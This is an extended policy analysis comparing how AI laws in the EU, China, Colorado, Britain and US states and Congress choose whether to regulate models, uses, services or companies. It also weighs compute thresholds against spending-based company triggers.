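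One method in environmental law is the environmental impact assessment, which applies to a project, such as a motorway, before officials approve it. The developer studies the likely effects, the public can comment, and officials must take the results into account, although they may still approve a harmful project. This method depends on a project needing approval, and nobody had to approve an AI training run. A carbon market is better suited to harm with many contributors. Since 2005, the EU has capped total emissions from certain industries and required each plant to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Officials can set the total and divide it up because a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted.

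| Law | Trigger | Who must act | What AI policy lacked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The platform or search engine | A count of the people a model reaches through other companies' products |
| Countercyclical buffer | Credit well above its trend | Every bank that lends in the country | Comparable figures on safety testing |
| Impact assessment | A project likely to have significant effects | The project's developer and the approving authority | A point at which officials approve a model |
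| Carbon market | Emissions from a covered plant | The plant's operator | A unit for adding up contributions to a social harm |

Courts can sometimes use such a unit too. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had pointed out that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's total, roughly the same defense that each of Parfit's torturers could give. The court held that every country must do its share. It could determine that share only because scientists had already agreed on how to count emissions.

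Smuha accepts that AI's effects on society are harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking abstract interests into parts, as existing indexes of the rule of law do when they compare countries. That would help a monitoring agency notice a decline, but it would be much less useful for deciding which company owed what, because a country's score could fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

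### How "systemic risk" became a property of a model

In banking, systemic risk is the danger that trouble will spread until the financial system stops working. It arises from the connections between banks, so even a bank that looks sound by itself can add to it. The Digital Services Act tied the term more closely to individual companies, but the systemic risks it covers can come from how people use a service as well as from how the service works.

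The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so the effects can be as wide as those of systemic risk in banking. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

A threshold for individual models can miss harm that many models cause together. Suppose ten companies each train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Together, the ten models write most of the text people read online, and newspapers can no longer afford reporters. None of the ten would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate one because of its many users. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose such a risk even if hardly anyone used it.

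Paz (2025) broadens this complaint in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that AI regulation treats risk as a property of a system, although harm often emerges from how companies, users and regulators adapt to one another. A rule may reduce the harm in one place and move it somewhere harder to see. The paper is more convincing as a criticism than as a guide to drafting rules, because its recommendations, such as simulating a policy before adopting it, still leave officials to decide whom the policy should bind.

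The EU probably defined the term this way because the AI Act is built like a product safety law, which places duties on whoever puts a product on the market. Any risk the Act covered therefore had to belong to a product with a provider. Here the lack of an addressee does seem to have shaped the law. Legislators worried about society as a whole wrote that worry into the definition, then attached it to models, which had providers. But companies are identifiable legal entities too, so the lack of an addressee explains why the EU wanted an identifiable target better than why it chose the model as the trigger.

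### Societal risks in the Code of Practice

The Act left the details of what providers should look for to its code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Every provider that signs its safety chapter must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
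- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

A separate part of the code covers wider harms, requiring providers to follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code's examples include damage to democratic processes, the environment and economic security, as well as the concentration of power. The code requires a full assessment of the four specified risks, but each provider decides whether its own model poses any of these other risks seriously enough to need one.

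The late 2024 drafts of the code required every provider to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March 2025 draft made this optional, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected. The final code again required providers to consider such risks, but did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list.

Three of the four specified risks are well suited to tests of an individual model. A tester can, for example, ask a model to help with a cyberattack and see how far it gets. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is closer to a societal harm, but a tester can still measure how persuasive a model is. The minister who dismisses a genuine recording as fake has not used a model to manipulate anyone, so his lie would fall outside that category. A race between developers isn't on the compulsory list either.

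The methods are unsettled even for the specified risks. The code calls for providers to use "state of the art" techniques to work out how a risk might lead to harm and how likely it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the code doesn't define these techniques and that there is no consensus on what they are. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. It leaves out job losses and biased algorithms. So the research that might make the code more precise also concentrates on the harms easiest to connect to a model.

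### Harms nobody could reach, and harms nobody had prepared for

London's smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and nobody could have traced a particular death to a particular chimney. An argument that smog had no addressee would have sounded sensible until Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, which made addressees of local councils and everyone with a chimney. The Act allowed councils to declare areas where chimneys couldn't emit smoke, and helped households pay for new fireplaces.

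Several of the harms from AI resemble smog before 1956. One is dependence on a few models. The October 2023 note in Brussels had already suggested counting how many high-risk applications used each model, and a regulator with that count could require hospitals and banks to have a substitute ready, as financial supervisors already do for some outside services. Another is a domestic race to cut testing, which lawmakers could address by setting a common minimum. A third is job losses, for which the addressee could be the government itself, since it can pay for benefits and retraining without deciding which company's model replaced which worker. In all three cases, lawmakers lacked a finished instrument and much of the data, but they could have ordered somebody to start collecting the data.

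The loss of trust in evidence is different. Laws can make fakes easier to spot and punish some of the people who make them, but no authority can guarantee that the public will believe what is true, and a government powerful enough to try would be more dangerous than the fakes.

A single legislature may also be unable to regulate a race between countries. Saeri and colleagues note that most legislation works within countries, while competitive dynamics cross borders. Congress could make every American developer test for six months, but it couldn't give the same order to a laboratory in Beijing. Covering both would take an agreement between governments, with some way for each to check what the other was training.

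## Laws of the same years that chose a different unit

In 2023, a laboratory in Beijing had to follow AI rules because it offered a chatbot to the public, regardless of how much computing power it had used in training. Colorado and Britain also chose units other than the model, as did the EU in a different part of the AI Act. A good explanation of model-based law should also account for these choices.

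### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What other governments should have done if it is right |
|---|---|
| The danger lies in the model | Regulated models too, at least where they feared catastrophe |
| Officials chose what they could measure | Picked whatever they already knew how to count, which need not be compute |
| Developers shaped the choice | Adopted model rules where leading developers had influence, and seldom elsewhere |
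| Timing after ChatGPT | Used whatever text was nearly ready when ChatGPT came out |
| Society-wide harms had no addressee | Failed to base any duty on an effect on society |

In its stronger form, the first prediction is that any government facing models like GPT-4 would regulate models, because the technology leaves lawmakers no real choice. A weaker form applies only to lawmakers worried about catastrophes. All five are predictions only in a loose sense, because the laws already exist and it is easy to fit a prediction to a known result.

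### China: services that could sway opinion

China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, effective August 15. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The duties fall on the service's provider, including a company that sells access through an API. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house has no duties under the measures, even if the model is the largest in the country.

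Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated images and videos, and stop illegal output, retraining the model if necessary. Their services must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator.

Most of this system already existed. The regulator had applied the same test of opinion and mobilisation to services such as blogs and chat groups in 2018. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a registry of algorithms that China set up in 2021 and has since extended to frontier AI. In practice, the filing worked much like a licence. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on August 31, 2023, after getting approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator counted 302 registered services.

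In China, the service triggers regulation, but some of the duties concern the model behind it. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies building on another developer's foundation model were supposed to choose one already on file. Caputo also points out that the measures cover training and data as well as use.

Scholars in Beijing were also considering a more model-based law. In 2023, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences circulated a draft that would require government permission to deploy models on a "negative list" and extra reporting for frontier models. The draft was an academic proposal, and Caputo found no official version in early 2025.

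### Colorado: decisions about people

Colorado's lawmakers were mainly worried about discrimination. The act that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024 applied to AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about someone, or were a substantial factor in one. The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers decisions in eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A landlord who used AI to choose tenants would have come under the act whether the software ran on GPT-4 or a small model built for that job.

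The act required both a system's developer and the "deployer" who used it to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists what a deployer could do to show such care. The landlord would have had to assess the system's effects, review it every year, tell applicants about it, and let rejected applicants correct their data and appeal, to a human if feasible. If he discovered that the system had discriminated, he would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

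An earlier version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), introduced on April 10, 2024, also required developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, summarise their training content, and tell companies that built on a model what it could and couldn't do. It defined such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is almost identical to the one in the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved four weeks earlier. The bill's exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks also closely follow the EU's.

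The summary of the enacted law lists no duties for general-purpose models. Colorado's legislators therefore had the option of a rule about models and did not adopt it. But the rule mostly concerned paperwork and had no compute threshold, so its omission is weak evidence of how they would have handled catastrophic risks.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessment, the risk management programme and the duty to report discrimination. The new law still applies to consequential decisions, but no longer to those about legal services. From January 1, 2027, deployers must tell people when they use automated technology in such decisions and explain an unfavourable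 decision within 30 days. They must also offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) can apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, but only in limited circumstances. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A company also does not count as a "developer" if someone builds its component into a decision-making tool without its knowledge. So if a recruitment firm built a hiring tool on a general-purpose model without the model developer's knowledge, the developer would ordinarily have no duties under the law.

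Colorado also passed a law in 2026 that regulates a service. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators will have to estimate their users' ages, disclose that users are talking to AI, and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm.

It isn't clear when Colorado will be able to enforce its law on automated decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a court order of April 27, agreed to by the parties, bars the attorney general from acting on any violation of either version of the law that occurs before a cut-off date, set at 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request for a preliminary injunction. The order does not strike down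 the law. Colorado adopted its rules on November 19, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This gave xAI 28 days, until December 17, to file its request, though it might not file one, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

### Britain: existing regulators first

The British government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on March 29, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed no immediate legislation and no new regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. In one of its examples, a chatbot that sorted customers' questions for an online clothes shop would get lighter treatment than a similar one used in medical diagnosis.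 A hospital would answer to health regulators and a bank to financial ones. Each regulator's existing law would determine what triggered a duty and who had to meet it, and the principles would guide how the regulator applied that law.

The white paper noted that training compute was easier to track than data or talent. It mentioned that developers might have to report models above a certain size, an idea close to the reporting duty in Biden's order seven months later. But it called specific rules for foundation models premature, and the government decided against a reporting duty for the time being.

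British policy then moved towards models, through the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024, the government said it might eventually need binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. Labour won the election that July and promised legislation for those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In early 2025, Caputo expected a bill within weeks. None appeared, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Britain still relies on existing regulators and on developers who agree to have their models tested. Caputo sees an advantage in this, because Britain has few binding rules and so has avoided many of the difficulties of keeping them up to date.

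### The EU's rules on uses

The EU offers the clearest comparison, because the same institutions regulated both models and uses in one statute. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose falls within a list of sensitive areas. Fry explains that these include critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. Most of the duties fall on the provider, with some on the organisation that uses the system.

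Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database where required, and sign a declaration that the system complies. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial change. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must do all this for the tool, while the model's developer has its own duties under a separate chapter.

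The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The law moved the start for the sensitive areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A major reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The duties for the largest models had already applied for almost a year by then. This fits the explanation from measurement fairly well, since the Commission has a handful of model developers to supervise, while the high-risk rules need standards for many kinds of system and authorities in 27 countries.

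### Which predictions survive

| Law or policy | Harm it mainly addresses | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, section 4.2 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Model |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Large-scale harm, including weapons and cyberattacks | Model |
| California's SB 1047 | Mass casualties and very costly attacks | Model |
| EU high-risk rules | Unsafe products and violations of rights | Use |
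| Colorado's 2024 act | Discrimination against individuals | Use |
| China's interim measures | Illegal or politically unwelcome content | Service |
| Britain's white paper | Whatever each regulator already dealt with | Use |

The stronger form of the first prediction fails, because governments facing similar technology chose three different units. China is a slightly unfair test, since OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there, but Chinese companies were building similar chatbots. The weaker form does much better, because all the texts in the table that are mainly about catastrophe apply to models, and none of the others do. Britain fits it less well, because its ministers spoke publicly about catastrophic risks from 2023 onwards, yet it still passed no law on models.

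American states have since followed much the same pattern. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes two main tracks. California, New York and, in July 2026, Illinois passed laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models, while other state laws cover particular uses such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's law on decisions made with AI fits neither track. The same models are available in all these states, so differences in the technology can't explain why their laws differ.

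The prediction about developers fails in its simple form. Britain has no model law, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and leading developers promised Britain early access to their models. The EU has one despite having few leading developers, some of which campaigned against strict rules. Perhaps developers' influence usually produces no binding rules. That would fit Britain, and xAI's lawsuit shows that a developer may also fight a law about uses. But it wouldn't explain why the governments that did pass binding rules chose to regulate models.

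Ease of measurement remains a plausible explanation for how governments regulate AI. China used the algorithm registry it already had, while the United States and the European Union counted the computing operations used to train a model. Ease of measurement explains less well whether governments regulate models at all, because British officials knew in March 2023 that compute was easy to track and still preferred to wait.

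The prediction about timing holds up well in Britain and China, where both governments built on existing policy. Britain's white paper developed a policy that the government had outlined in July 2022. China's 2023 measures extended the approach of its rules on deepfake services, which it had issued in November 2022, days before ChatGPT's release. The American and European rules on the most capable models were newer, so having a policy ready explains them less well.

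The fifth prediction fails as stated. Chinese officials placed a duty on companies whose services could affect public opinion, without having to prove that a chatbot had already changed anyone's mind. Their main concern was political control, so the measures are a poor model for protecting democratic debate, but they show that a government can respond to an effect on society by placing a duty on a particular company. None of the laws in the table directly regulates the race between developers.

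### Too few laws, and too much copying

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied their customs from each other or inherited them from a common source. If so, Tylor had counted one case several times. Comparisons of AI laws have the same problem. Colorado's first bill copied EU definitions, and Fry names Australia, Canada and the United States as countries that took steps towards the EU's way of classifying risks. When one government copies another, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the technology led them both to the same answer.

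The seven texts in the table are also too few. Each of the five causes could be present or absent in a given country, which makes 32 possible combinations, and seven texts can show at most seven. Some of the causes also tend to occur together. When Toner and Fist ran their workshops on frontier regulation in Washington, staff from Microsoft and OpenAI took part as technical contributors. Officials there can learn to count compute and come under developers' influence through the same conversations, so comparing Washington with Denver can't separate these two causes.

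Canada would be another useful case. Its government introduced an AI bill based on high-impact systems in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems in late 2023. The bill died in January 2025, but researchers could still compare the two versions and the reasons ministers gave for the changes. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, combines rules on high-impact uses with safety duties above a compute threshold. If records show whether officials took the threshold from American companies, Korean companies or other countries' laws, the law would be a good test of the argument about developers.

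Some of the most useful records may be in Colorado, where a rule on AI models was dropped from a bill within about a month. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill on April 24, 2024, and advanced it by a 3–2 vote. Testimony from that hearing and the successive versions of the bill might show whether legislators thought general-purpose models were harmless, found them too hard to define, or gave way to their developers.

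## Whether the company is a better unit than the model

Every law with a compute threshold depends on training compute being at least a rough guide to danger. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, when developers made models more capable mainly by training bigger ones on more text. Since late 2024 they have relied much more on other methods, and some critics now want the law to target the leading companies instead of their models.

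### What a count of training operations misses

In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some of o1's improvement came from this extra training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that work after the main training run now takes 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, up from about 1%.

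The rest came from inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a request. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 2 × 10^16, two hundred times as much, with no change in training compute. On many hard problems, this reasoning makes the answer more likely to be right.

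Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an extreme example in an October 2024 lecture, saying that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds a hand had improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger. Poker suits this kind of search unusually well, so a gain that large is unlikely in biology. But a threshold based only on training compute doesn't account for any gain from letting a model compute longer when it is used.

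Small models have also become much better. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They cite a Microsoft paper that gives it about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. If it is right, OpenAI would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion.

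Other companies can pass such abilities on with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. In DeepSeek's tests, the distilled model beat o1-mini on several benchmarks. The distilled model's total training compute was about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

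Counting training operations for each model also doesn't include how many copies are running. Developers increasingly build systems of agents, which are models that use software to take actions such as running code. One agent may split a task among dozens or hundreds of others. If someone runs a hundred copies of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, the legal count is still 5 × 10^24, because copying takes no training. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

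Sara Hooker had objected to compute as a measure of risk in July 2024, before o1, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She gave examples of small new models that outperformed much larger old ones, such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which she ranked above the previous year's 180-billion-parameter Falcon. By the usual formula, training the Llama model took about a fifth as much compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

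Most of this evidence is about general ability, not danger. A model that does well at competition mathematics may be no help to someone growing a pathogen. The exception is coding, because a model that writes good software is also likely to be better at finding flaws in it. So the evidence shows that compute has become a worse guide to what models can do, but only suggests that it has become a worse guide to risk.

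### How the thresholds have aged

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations no longer separates frontier models from less advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than that. By June 2025, it had counted more than 30 such models from 12 developers.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also considers a moving threshold covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. This threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change over the period. A regulator with a small staff could plan for that number, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it learned how much compute its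 rivals had used.

Caputo argued that if models kept improving while the main training run stopped growing, laws written around that run would become less effective just as the risks increased, whatever threshold they set. In early 2025, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. One estimate put the world's stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens, so data would run out after a few more rounds of growth. Other experts disputed that developers were hitting a limit.

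Caputo also noticed how much the EU's rule depended on officials knowing the industry. The Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute, but it can't examine every general-purpose model to find the dangerous ones. He suspected that regulators were counting on the industry having a few known leaders, so that whenever OpenAI made a new model, regulators could decide to cover it. If so, the EU's model-based rule already worked partly as a rule about companies.

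His expectation that many more companies would soon produce frontier models has not clearly come true. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI laws, still placed the main risks with a handful of well-funded developers and noted that only the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations. Compute can still help identify the companies at the frontier, but it is much less useful for judging the models just behind it.

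### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer, in July 2025, was to make the company the trigger. Part of their argument is that training compute is getting harder to define, and they list questions that a legislature would have to settle:

- If a training run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a developer tries a new technique and it doesn't improve the model, does that compute count?
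- If a model keeps learning after release, does the computation used to run it count as training?
- If a very large model discovers a better design, and the developer uses the design to train a smaller model below the threshold, does the law cover the smaller model too?

They accept that a law could answer all of these, and the EU has answered one of their other questions by counting the compute used to make synthetic data. They worry that different states would give different answers, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. Developers could also arrange their work to stay just under the threshold, and officials would then have to audit training methods that few of them understand.

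A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would make the law apply to them. Such a law would also require officials to know already which properties are dangerous, when one of the main purposes of regulation at this stage is to find out.

Some risks don't come from a model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by staff, or managers quietly abolishing an internal check. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has dangerous biological data. Testing each model alone could miss what the agent might do using the weaker model.

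Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers with banks. The law supervises the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is managed badly. With drugs, the law can approve the pill, since a pill that leaves the factory in good condition rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later. A widely used AI service is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps watching for new attacks.

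Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect a spending test to need fewer revisions than a compute test because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. A spending test would also be easier for legislators who aren't AI experts to follow, and it would exempt start-ups.

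Regulating the company would avoid having to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a duty that applies to each new model needs a rule for distinguishing a new model from a modified old one. A covered company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

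Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject regulating uses as the main defence against frontier risks, because legislators would have to foresee how people will use systems whose abilities keep widening, and the rules would reach far more businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill covering AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. It defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good criticism of that bill, but a narrower definition would solve much of the problem. Colorado's second attempt at such a law, which dropped the impact assessments, is some evidence that legislators can reduce a law's scope without abandoning it.

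### Small firms and other objections

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled firms as one in areas such as banking and labour law. They add that such a trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with small firms. A company could release a dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion, especially after others have shown how to build one. They admit that regulating the leading companies might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they believe it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would bring risks of their own. They say they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier, and suggest that society might have to invest heavily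 in protecting its infrastructure.

The risk of missing a small firm with a dangerous model is a strong objection to a company trigger only if a model threshold would catch that firm, and model thresholds handle this case badly too. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, so it would have escaped both the US and EU thresholds unless the European Commission had designated it.

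Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't fully avoid the problem of defining a frontier model. Their sample law has to specify which research spending counts, and it does so by describing advanced models trained on broad data to do many kinds of intellectual work. The definition is therefore still open to dispute when deciding which spending to count. This probably matters less than it does when regulating individual models, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI will be over the threshold under almost any reasonable definition.

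After he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. It sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model's abilities or its effect on the world, and recommends choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose. For example, a legislature that wants to protect start-ups might count employees, but one that wants to prevent misuse should look at what the model can do.

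The experts then add three practical criteria: when a regulator can first determine the figure, how well people can measure it, and whether anyone other than the developer can check it. The last criterion matters because New York City let employers decide whether a law on automated hiring tools covered them. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found that only 18 had published the audit the law called for.

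| Possible trigger | When officials could know it | Ease of measurement | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly standard methods, which newer techniques complicate | Whoever operates the computers |
| Results of risk tests | After training | No agreement on which tests to trust | Outside testers with access |
| Effect on the world, such as number of users | After release | Difficult, especially for published models | Market monitors |
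| Yearly spending on AI research | From the company's budget | Ordinary accounting, once the law defines the research | Auditors |

The last row applies these criteria to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which does rather well. But Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds for developers. They point out that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have few employees for their importance, while a test of overall size would include large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. This objection applies much more to tests based on staff or total revenue than to those based on spending on AI research. DeepSeek remains a problem for both kinds of test, since outsiders don't know how much it spends.

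The experts concluded that compute should not be the only test and may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They found tests of risk and measures of real effects more promising, but not yet ready.

### What lawmakers kept and what they changed

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. He had complained that the earlier bill singled out large models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty to prevent critical harm, its compulsory audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

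Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also sets a threshold for the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover models they use only internally. The law took effect in January 2026, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

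New York moved further towards making the company the unit of regulation while writing its law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law keeps the compute threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation says all three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, but complains that none guarantees a framework is good enough.

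Utah's legislature considered a similar design. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the senate.

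The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the model to decide whether the law covers a company, and the company's size to decide how much the company must do. Each tier in this table includes the duties of the one above it.

| Developer | Test | Duties added |
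|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

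Several details of the bill address Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaints. Its count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its spending total includes a company's affiliates and counts money regardless of how accountants classify it. The middle tier's spending threshold is a billion dollars over three years, or about $333 million a year, so that tier would cover smaller developers than the pair's sample law would. But the bill also requires revenue, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

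The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Yet it requires them to consider improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If models trained with 10^25 operations began to show dangerous abilities, officials would need a new law to cover those models.

The bill's most drastic power applies to a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

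Trahan began rewriting the bill while it was still in committee. The original would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which could have prevented the patchwork of definitions that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. Critics had attacked a similar clause in an earlier draft, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build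 new models. Unless Congress passes the bill before its new session opens in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Senators were negotiating a stricter bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of certain models, subject to appeal in court. It would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". The negotiators hadn't published a definition, but Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had such models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

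A much harsher proposal relies entirely on compute. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until there was a federal review process, with prison terms of up to 20 years. If that summary is accurate, the pause would start at a level that dozens of models had already passed by mid-2025. Such a rough filter is much less tolerable when it leads to prison than when it leads to a form and a phone call.

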